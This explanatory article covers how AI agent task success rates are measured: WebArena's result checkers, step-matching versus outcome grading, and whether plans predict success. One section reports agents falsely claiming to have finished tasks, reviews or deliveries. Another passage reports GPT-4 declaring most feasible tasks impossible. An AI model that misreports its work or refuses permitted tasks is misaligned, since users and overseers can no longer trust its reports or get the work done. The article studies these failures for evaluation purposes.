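# Task success rate for AI agents: scoring the final result, not the plan or the explanation

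## What a task success rate measures

Task success rate is the share of assigned tasks in which an AI agent achieves the required end result, such as a changed database record, a correct file or a right answer. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, a browser or a whole computer. Researchers publish success rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and companies that build agents run private benchmarks with their own tasks.

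The task success rate is a simple average. Most of the work, and most of the room for error, is in deciding whether each run succeeded.

### One run, from request to result

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 tasks on working copies of familiar kinds of website, including an online shop, a code-hosting service and a discussion forum. One task, given in a single line, tells the agent to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC".

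The forum is the environment, meaning the websites, machine or databases that the agent acts on. It runs on the evaluator's own computer and holds 127,390 posts from Reddit in 95 sub-forums, including one for New York. Before a run, the evaluator can restart the forum from a stored image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute and removes anything left by an earlier run. Without this reset, a question about cars from yesterday's run could be mistaken for one from today's.

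A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. At each step the scaffold sends the model the request, the address of the current page and a text outline of the page with every button, link and field numbered. The model replies with one action, such as clicking element 1582 or typing a sentence into a field. The scaffold carries out the action in the browser and sends back the resulting page. In a successful run, the model might open the list of forums, choose the one for New York, start a new post, type the question and submit it. The model then issues a stop action. In the WebArena experiments, a run also ended after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent kept repeating one action on an unchanged page.

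The run produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. It also adds a post to the forum, which is the deliverable, or what the task asked for. The final state is the condition of the environment when the agent stops, together with any answer or file the agent produced.

A checker, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. Here a short program finds the newest post and tests whether its address contains the name of the New York forum and whether its text contains the words "a car in NYC". The program doesn't check how the agent made the post. It is also cruder than a human reader. A post asking whether it is worth having a car in New York City would complete the task but fail the test, which is a false fail. The program would also give a false pass to a complaint about the cost of parking a car in NYC, even though the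 post asks nothing.

Terms for these parts vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls a run a "trial", the checker a "grader", the trajectory a "transcript" and the final state the "outcome".

### What a grader could look at

Suppose the agent does every step correctly except the last, pressing the submit button, and then stops with a message that the question is online. A grader has five kinds of evidence about this run, and they support different conclusions.

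- The plan, if the agent wrote one, is sound: find the New York forum, start a post, write the question, submit it. It is evidence that the model can work out how a forum operates.
- The explanation, meaning the reasoning that the model writes before each action, is sensible too, except perhaps at the very end. It helps a developer find the point where the run went astray.
- The sequence of actions agrees with a competent person's in every step but one, so a grader who gives marks per step would give a high one. The same grader would mark down an agent that reached the forum through the search box, even if its question went up.
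- The closing report is a false report of success, a statement that the agent finished a task that the final state shows it did not finish. It is a good guide to what the user now believes.
- The final state contains no new post. The task is not done, though nothing in the forum reveals how close the agent came.

Anthropic uses the example of a flight booking to distinguish an agent's report from the result. The agent may end by saying that it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

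In some tasks, the result is a written answer. Another WebArena request, "When was the last time I bought shampoo", requires only a date in reply and leaves the shop's records unchanged. A grader who reads the agent's reply is therefore grading the result, as long as the grader checks only the date and ignores how persuasively the agent describes its search.

### The formula

Take N tasks with one run each. Let s_i be 1 if the checker accepts run i and 0 otherwise. Then:

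success rate = (1/N) × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N)

A task success rate is the number of tasks completed successfully divided by the number attempted. It can be calculated for people as well as for models. Zhou and colleagues had five computer science students attempt 170 of the WebArena tasks, and the students succeeded on 133, a rate of 78.24%. Their rate was 74.68% (59 of 79) on tasks that asked for information and 81.32% (74 of 91) on the rest. Every task counts equally, so the same students would have scored lower on a benchmark with a larger share of information tasks.

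About half of the students' failures came from misreading the task or not finishing it, such as giving a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time, or a customer's name without the email address. The formula scores these failures as zero, the same as a run that made no progress, unless the benchmark awards partial scores.

### From matching actions to checking results

Much early scoring of web agents compared each step with a human demonstration instead of checking the final result. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and recorded the clicks and typing of a person demonstrating each task. The test ran on stored snapshots of the pages. At each step, the model received the person's earlier actions as its history and had to predict the next one. A step succeeded if the model picked the right page element and the right operation,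 including any text to type, and a task succeeded only if every step did.

A test like this is easy to repeat, and no model touches a live site. But a recording captures only one way to do a task, and many tasks have several. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that their method could mark correct attempts as failures for this reason. Requiring every step to be correct also lowered scores. On new tasks from familiar websites, the model with the most correct steps got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

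Researchers working on database queries had faced the same difficulty long before, and dealt with it by running the queries and comparing the results. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, traces this method back to 1996. A query for males older than 18 returns the same people whichever condition comes first, but an exact comparison of the text rejects one of the orderings. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) reported scores for both matching results and matching text. Its model produced the right result for 59.4% of questions, but only 48.3% of its queries were identical to the reference.

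Not all of that 11-point gap comes from correct queries that had been marked wrong, because scoring queries by their output removed one source of false fails but let in some false passes. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that a query can count the wrong column and still return the right number. *Spider* (2018), a later benchmark of the same kind, adds that two queries with different meanings can both return an empty value.

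The argument was even stronger for computer code, because a huge number of different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right one. A solution counted only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Chen and colleagues also computed BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text, and found that the scores of working and broken programs overlapped substantially. More recently, *CodeForge-MA* (2026) also used hidden tests for its main metric, an average of zeros and ones with the same expression as the success rate above. It used a text-similarity score only to follow the progress of training.

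WebArena brought this way of scoring to realistic websites in July 2023, and cited the work on queries and code as precedent. Its checkers replaced both the comparison of an agent's actions with a reference sequence and the stored snapshots that confined an agent to pages someone had already visited. According to the paper, earlier agent benchmarks such as MiniWoB++, WebShop and ALFRED also checked results, but in simplified surroundings.

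Half a year later, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) scored the same 90 Mind2Web tasks both ways in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. For the live test, a person watched each agent work on the actual website and judged whether it completed the task.

| Agent | Every action matches the recording | At most one mismatch | Task completed on the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, a small model trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
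| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, which also sees screenshots | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the page element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct on its own matched the recording throughout on only 3 tasks but completed 34. Allowing one mismatch did not fix the measure, because it helped FLAN-T5-XL most, which then scored twice as high as GPT-4 even though GPT-4 completed more tasks on live sites (12 against 8). That reversal rests on a handful of tasks, and all of these models are long out of date. The gap between 3 and 34 is much harder to explain by chance, and Zheng and colleagues attributed it to the fact that tasks can be completed in different ways.

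The older method is still in use. *AgentBench* (2023), which came out a month after WebArena, kept the step success rate as the main metric for its web-browsing tasks because models at the time rarely got a whole task right. In 2026, "task success rate" can refer to either method. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a "task success rate" on Mind2Web that counts the tasks in which every predicted step matched the annotation, with no live run. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) reports both step matching on stored pages and results from WebArena's checkers on live copies of the sites.

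### Choices behind a reported rate

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the procedures behind a score: which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. For agents, the protocol also includes the design of the scaffold and the set-up of the closed environment in which they run. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, starts with deciding what the evaluation is for, before any of these choices.

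A success rate also depends on the choice of tasks, which can differ between papers that use the same benchmark. *Why Generate a Click?* reports WebArena results on 174 test tasks with a limit of 25 steps, while the original WebArena has 812 tasks and a limit of 30. Success rates from the two setups are not directly comparable.

The evaluator then has to specify the agent. A success rate measures a model and its scaffold together, as both Anthropic and Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, emphasize, and the instructions are part of the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues' first instructions told the agent to stop if it judged a task impossible. GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70%. Removing that instruction raised its score to 14.41%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but newer agents can still be sensitive to wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial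 Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 more recent models, describes agents that cope with genuine technical faults but fail when someone rewords the request.

Evaluators also need to decide whether to use live sites or copies, whether to reset the environment before every run or only after runs that change something, and how many steps to allow before a run counts as a failure.

The evaluator must say what counts as success and who or what checks for it. If a language model decides whether the run succeeded (an LLM judge), the evaluator should report its name and version. *Why Generate a Click?* names GPT-5.5 as the judge of answers whose wording can vary. The International Network advises evaluators to compare any automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample.

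Xu asks for cost, delay and safety violations to be reported alongside the success rate. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times, and they want the results for each task and the transcripts published as well as the average. Their reason is that an operator needs to know whether an agent's failures are predictable. If one agent always fails the same three tasks in ten and another fails a different three each time, both have a 70% success rate, but only the first agent's operator can know in advance which tasks not to give it.

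## Why benchmarks grade the result and not the plan or the agent's report

Most agent benchmarks decide success from the final state alone. One reason is that a task can be done in different ways, so a grader who compares an agent's plan with a reference plan will reject some good work. An agent can also fail to carry out a sound plan. Its report that it has finished may be wrong, so someone still has to check the result.

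### One task, several routes

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a system for testing agents on business tasks. In its main example, a traveller wants to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. A developer could write a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking, and update the support ticket. That test would fail an agent that read the ticket first, skipped the profile because it didn't need it, or repeated a lookup after a temporary fault, even though each of these agents can leave the same records as one that followed the order.

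ThinkingBox therefore checks the records. The booking must contain the request, and the support ticket must have the status "solved" and the right resolution. The agent must also warn the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. The database doesn't record this warning, so an LLM judge reads the agent's reply and answers a single yes-or-no question.

Written plans are harder to compare than tool calls, because two planners can describe the same route in more or less detail. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans by the small model GPT-5 nano with plans based on experts' notes for 104 tasks on live websites. The model's plans directly matched 60.6% of the human steps, split another 29.5% into smaller steps, and left out 4.2%. A grader who required a step-for-step match would mark the model down on almost 30% of the steps just for giving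 more detail.

Conversely, 29.4% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan. Aghzal and colleagues regard such steps as redundant or spurious, but one of their examples is a fallback, which is to search for guides elsewhere on the site if there is no suitable walkthrough for a video game. A fallback doesn't harm the result if the agent never needs it.

Comparing actions has the same problem, as the SeeAct experiment on live websites showed. An agent still shouldn't be free to take every route, because it can reach the right result by breaking a rule it was given. But banning particular actions restricts an agent much less than requiring a fixed sequence of steps.

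### From a sound plan to a finished task

Suppose that an agent has a correct plan of n steps, that it carries out each step correctly with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent of each other, then:

chance of success = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 steps without an error, and 30 steps is the limit for a run in the WebArena experiments. Tasks in the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0 can reach 318 steps, and the same agent would get through that many about 4% of the time.

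| Reliability per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | almost 0% | 14 |
| 99% | 74% | 4% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 693 |

The last column is calculated by solving the formula for the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s as ln(s)/ln(p). An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. A grader who scores steps or plans can therefore easily miss a large difference between two agents.

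Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, because real agents violate both of its assumptions. One is that no mistake can be repaired, but an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again. If an agent with 99% reliability per step noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand would ruin the task, and its success rate over 318 steps would rise from 4% to 73%. To repair a mistake, the agent has to notice it, and the mistake has to be reversible, which a sent payment may not be.

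Some evidence suggests that repair makes a large difference. Aghzal and colleagues found that one round of replanning, after the agent had explored the site and hit a problem, substantially improved task success. In ThinkingBox, Microsoft sorted the failed runs of 12 models by main cause. On average, 77.5% of the failed runs involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover.

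The formula also assumes that reliability stays constant, which can make it overestimate success. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. They gave the model a dictionary in which five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the samples. A constant reliability of about 95% per step would produce the same result.

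Reliability fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, so the length of the record could not be the only cause. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 whatever the record contained.

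Reasoning also helped models carry out long sequences in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, though both models are now well out of date. Adding numbers is also far simpler than using a website, where the agent has many possible actions and may have several correct plans.

In more realistic experiments, agents also fail when they are given a plan. Aghzal and colleagues gave web agents the human plans, with about three subgoals each. The agents completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks, according to an LLM judge. The models were small and cheap, and an agent built on a leading model would surely do better.

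In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had newer models play puzzle games on a grid, with one model as the planner and another as the actor. Each had to describe the state of the game in a fixed format. In 85% of the failed runs, the two contradicted each other at least once, for example about which column a box was in. These contradictions may not have caused the failures, so the researchers also gave both models correct facts about the game. With GPT-5.6-sol as the planner and GPT-5.6-terra as the actor, the success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%.

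Correct facts could have improved the plans as well as the actions. A separate test controlled for this by keeping the subgoal and the view of the game fixed and changing only what the actor knew. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B made progress with its first move in 32.2% of cases without the facts and in 80.9% with them. The subgoals were achievable, but the actor had misunderstood the situation without the facts.

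The best agents now carry out their plans far more reliably than before. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, most of which allowed 120 turns. The agents saw only screenshots and could act only through the browser. GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. They still misread values on the screen, which would put a wrong number in a spreadsheet even if the plan was good.

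An agent may also depart from its own plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a plan and then passed it to a standard scaffold that chose one action at a time (*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*). A program checked whether the declared steps appeared in the run in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. Depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of runs passed this test on three of the benchmarks, and between 42% and 68% passed on WebArena. Long plans passed least often. With DeepSeek-V4 on Mind2Web, 73% of the shortest plans passed, but only 6% of those with more than ten steps did. Grading the plans would therefore often have meant grading something the agent did not do.

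### Following the plan and finishing the task

Plan-following could still be a useful substitute for success if the agents that followed a plan closely were nearly always the ones that succeeded. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in real software projects. All the runs used the SWE-agent scaffold, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

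SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases. The agent should navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues compared eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with runs of the project's existing tests added
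- the standard plan with a closing summary added
- the standard plan with patching moved ahead of reproduction
- the standard plan repeated every five steps

They measured compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, using three components. Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order compliance looks at when each phase first appears, finds the largest group of phases that started in the planned order, and divides its size by the number of phases in the plan. Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds something of its own. The overall score is their geometric mean:

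compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent began reproducing the bug at step 1, navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. Three started in the planned order, so order compliance is 0.75. With no added phases, the overall score would be the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91, even though the patch did not fix the bug.

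In runs with the standard plan, successful runs had significantly higher compliance for only two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was well within chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, though this could also be chance (p = 0.285). The researchers attribute this to GPT-5 mini often skipping reproduction on easy bugs and following the plan more closely on hard ones. Rewarding compliance would then have given this model extra credit on the hard bugs.

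The plan is still useful. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it, and repeating it every five steps improved results. The two DeepSeek models lost the most without the plan, even though they had followed it less closely than the others. A plan can apparently help to focus a model that does not keep to it, so the benefit of having a plan is weak evidence that following it closely helps.

A poor plan did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse without any plan, but notably worse with a plan that left out reproduction. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, a phase it used to catch and correct faulty patches. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop without the reproduction phase, but in 349 of those runs it wrote tool calls in the wrong format, so part of its drop reflects trouble with the scaffold rather than the quality of the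 plan.

Each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it had no plan. After repeated runs to allow for chance, 4 to 16 remained. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug and then keep trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model may have seen some of the solutions in training. They conclude that strict compliance with a plan is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

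Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, made a much smaller change to the plan, and agents followed the plan much more closely. The researchers chose tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first, and wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which came first. Three models attempted each of 40 tasks three times with each plan and three times with no plan, for a total of 1,080 complete runs.

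In the retail and airline tasks, the agents almost always followed the plan. Changing it from B-first to A-first raised the chance of looking up A first by 82 to 100 percentage points, but task success hardly changed. GPT-5.6-luna succeeded on 80.0% of its retail runs without a plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. Across the retail and airline tasks, the changes in success compared with no plan ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and all 12 of the 95% intervals included or touched zero.

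Across all the tasks, the changes ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points. Both extremes come from AgentDojo, a set of tasks in applications such as email and banking. With 36 runs in each condition, the largest loss amounts to seven runs and the largest gain to three. The researchers gave no intervals for AgentDojo because its 12 tasks share only four application environments. *The Default Trap* acknowledges that the intervals in the other two domains are also too wide to rule out a real benefit or harm. The experiment shows that an agent can follow an instruction about its route almost perfectly without any detectable gain in success. It doesn't show how much plans help in general, because the two plans differed in only one priority.

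The title refers to the mistake of measuring a plan's influence on an agent only by removing the plan. In a separate experiment on retail tasks, GPT-5.6-luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% without a plan, and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The agent was following its instructions, but removing the A-first plan changed the share by only 6 points because that plan asked for what the agent usually did anyway. Anyone who tested only that change might have concluded that the agent was ignoring the plan.

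### Reports of work that the agent did not do

In the quiet-room example, the agent asks for the booking reference, checks the reservation and tells the traveller that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. The traveller finds out at check-in. Microsoft presents this as an illustration, not a recorded run. Its analysis of real runs suggests that this exact failure, in which the agent looks things up but never attempts the change, is fairly rare, at 2.5% of failed runs on average. Agents can also give false reports when they fail in other ways, and several researchers have counted these reports.

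Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 published runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark that compares the final state with the required one. Advani used text patterns to sort the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs into false reports of success, honest admissions of failure and unclear cases. Human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

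| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False reports, share of failed runs | False reports, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

A user of the airline or retail agents would have received a false report in roughly one conversation in ten. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a repair has worked, which may be why false reports were rare there. Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis because there were only 15 cases in a single domain of this kind. The share of failures with a false report also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to conclude that the action must have worked, without checking the records.

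Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where some agents end a run by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database, so there was no closing message to interpret. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had marked 75.8% as "success". This figure excludes runs that stopped without a status and agents that always recorded success. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old.

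An alternative to checking the final state is to have another model read the transcript for signs of a false report. Advani tried this with five LLM judges and several sets of instructions, and measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best judge reached 0.64, and even giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, which false reports usually have.

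A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When each method could flag the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false reports and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier's AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. It can help a company decide which conversations to review, but it can't replace checking the database.

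Better agents make fewer mistakes, but they do not necessarily report the ones they make. The best models scored 98% in the office test, but across all models, in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation. Artificial Analysis gives partial scores, so many of these attempts may have been almost entirely correct. For the seven models it audited, misreading the screen accounted for between 48% and 100% of the lost points. If an agent misreads a 3 as an 8 and doesn't notice, that error makes both its spreadsheet and its report wrong.

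Agents sometimes report success even when they have evidence that they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images the agents had already received recognized the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

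Agents may also check the wrong thing. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents across several devices, reports that they often confirm that a file exists or that a command ran without looking at the contents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had taken every step it reported, but had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the request was about. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined one agent's final reports from 35 failed command-line tasks, and in all 35 the agent said it had verified every requirement.

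The rates are sometimes lower. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another test with robots, required agents to state at the end of each run whether they had succeeded. Three agents falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Requiring an explicit verdict may reduce false claims, but it can't fully explain the lower rates, because the AppWorld agents recorded a verdict too. The rates vary so much between settings that a developer can't assume a standard rate of false reports and correct for it.

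Checking only the final state also has a drawback, because it misses false statements the agent makes along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool refused. One agent apologized for the error, while the other falsely said it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and delivered them, so the checker gave both full reward. Evaluators who care about such false statements have to measure them separately from the success rate.

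Some tasks also leave too little behind to grade by checking the final state. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a payment service, and compared each report with a record of the files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% did not mention the unopened files.

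The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, so the problem is not limited to old systems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues needed the trajectory to discover the false claims, because a short list of defects looks much the same whether the agent read all the files or half of them.

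### When a plan deserves a grade

The best reason to grade plans and trajectories is to find out why an agent failed. An agent that chose a hopeless approach and one that chose well but then clicked the wrong button both score zero, though they need different fixes. Oota and colleagues separated these causes by running every task under each of four planning methods, such as a fixed plan or a search among several candidate plans. If another method solved the task, the failure was due to the agent's choice of method.

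Scaffolds that forced the agent to keep to its chosen method raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. Examining the plans had revealed the problem, and the success rate then showed whether the fix worked.

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, argue for reporting measures of trajectory quality alongside success. They collected 794 human reference runs on WebArena and proposed five such measures, which cover things such as recovery from mistakes and unnecessary repetition. An agent that decided one step at a time stayed closer to the human runs and had an overall success rate of 38.41%. An agent that wrote its whole plan in advance was better at choosing the right page element, with 89% accuracy. A developer can use that difference to decide which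 part to work on. But ranking agents by their closeness to a human run penalizes good work that takes another route.

A plan can also be checked before the agent acts. A test of the final state can show that an agent deleted the wrong folder or paid the wrong person, but only afterwards. It makes sense for a person or a program to review the plan before any action that can't be undone, whatever the benchmark grades.

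Reviewing a plan can catch only some of its problems. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a program checked plans written by language models against the rules of the available tools. With the small model gpt-oss-20b, 23% of planning turns ended with an invalid plan even after a repair attempt, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini. But some plans that passed still contained extra steps that changed records, or had record-changing steps in the wrong order.

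In some tasks, the plan is the result. A travel-planning benchmark, for example, asks the agent for an itinerary and grades it. The checker can test whether the itinerary stays within the budget and whether the traveller could make the connections. It is difficult to do this without requiring one particular itinerary.

*DisasterBench* (2026) asks models for a workflow, a sequence of tool calls with all their inputs, and scores it by exact match with a reference. Llama-3.3-70B chose the right tools on 60.94% of the tasks but matched the whole reference on only 38.63%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors in the details, like giving a tool the wrong input, that would make the workflow fail. Exact match is a fair test as long as each task has only one correct workflow. Otherwise, it fails correct workflows that differ from the reference.

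A checker can grade a plan by simulating it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses PDDL, a formal language that specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. The checker works through the plan one action at a time, rejects it if an action is impossible, and otherwise tests whether the final state meets the goal. Any valid plan passes, including one the benchmark's designers had not thought of. This works only if someone can write down all the rules of the environment, which is feasible for a puzzle but much harder for a live website.

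## How success is defined for web tasks

Nobody can write down all the rules of a typical website, so web benchmarks usually test what a run produced instead of simulating the agent's plan. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, each with its own success test that checks the agent's answer or the state of the site. Zhou and colleagues created the tasks from 241 templates with blanks to fill in, such as a request to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. Each template produced 3.3 tasks on average.

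### Checking an answer

When a task asks for information, the agent gives its answer as it stops, and the checker compares this with a reference answer. Two annotators worked out each reference answer, and a third decided if they disagreed. WebArena has three ways of comparing answers:

| Function | What passes | Example task | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | An answer identical to the reference | Name the customer with the most cancellations | Samantha Jones |
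| Must include | An answer that contains every required piece of text | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | Sean Miller; sean@gmail.com |
| Fuzzy match | An answer that a language model judges to mean the same | Compare walking and driving times between two places | walking: 2h58min; driving: 21min |

Exact match works for answers with a single natural form. It would reject the reply "The customer is Samantha Jones", so the task has to make clear that the user wants only the name. The "must include" check accepts full sentences, but it also accepts irrelevant text, so an agent that copied out the entire customer list would pass the second task as long as the list contained Sean Miller and his email address.

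Fuzzy match uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to grade answers that people can write in many ways. The model can treat "2h58min" and "2:58" as the same time. It can also check that each time goes with the right mode of travel, whereas a search for the two times alone would pass an answer that swapped them. GPT-4's instructions are to help a teacher grade a student's answer as correct, incorrect or partially correct, and only "correct" scores. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 for 82 tasks. In 49 of them, the answer was a date or a length of time, which a program could also have converted to a standard form.

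### Checking the state of the site

Other tasks require the agent to change something or reach a certain page. For these, a locator fetches the relevant content, and the test applies the exact match or must include check to it. The locator can be a database query, a call to the site's API (the interface that lets programs use the site directly), or JavaScript that selects one element of a page. The test writers had to carry out each task in full and inspect the states along the way, which is a good way to learn what state a successful run produces.

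Some tests need only one condition. For the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" on the code-hosting site, the locator gets the address of the agent's current page, which must equal the address of the list of merge requests filtered by the user's name.

The request to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC" has a test of four lines, where s stands for the sequence of states during the run:

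1. `url=locate_latest_post_url(s)` looks at the last state and finds the address of the newest post.
2. `body=locate_latest_post_body(s)` opens that address and reads the text of the post with JavaScript.
3. `must_include(URL, "/f/nyc")` checks that the post is in the New York forum, whose name forms part of the address.
4. `must_include(body, "a car in NYC")` checks that the post contains this phrase.

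The last line causes the false fails and false passes over wording, but the other lines have gaps too. The first selects only the newest post for grading, so an agent that posts the question correctly and then adds a stray post elsewhere will fail. An agent that posts the question five times will pass. The third line would accept any other forum whose name begins with "nyc". The test also checks nothing else on the site, so it would pass an agent that had deleted one of the user's old posts.

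A more careful test could compare the posts before and after the run and require exactly one new post by the user, with everything else unchanged. The post's wording is harder to check. The evaluator can have a language model judge whether the post asks the right question. Alternatively, the request can specify the exact text, but then the agent no longer has to write the question itself.

### Tasks with no solution

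Some WebArena tasks are impossible. In one, the agent has to find a shop's phone number, which isn't on the shop's site. Others require a permission the user doesn't have or a function the site lacks. The agent succeeds by saying that the task can't be done, and the reference answer is "N/A". These tasks test whether an agent makes up an answer when there isn't one.

In their 2023 experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 with and without an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. The published percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible and give these counts:

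| Model | Told to stop if the task seems impossible | Feasible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognized (of 36) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | No | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |

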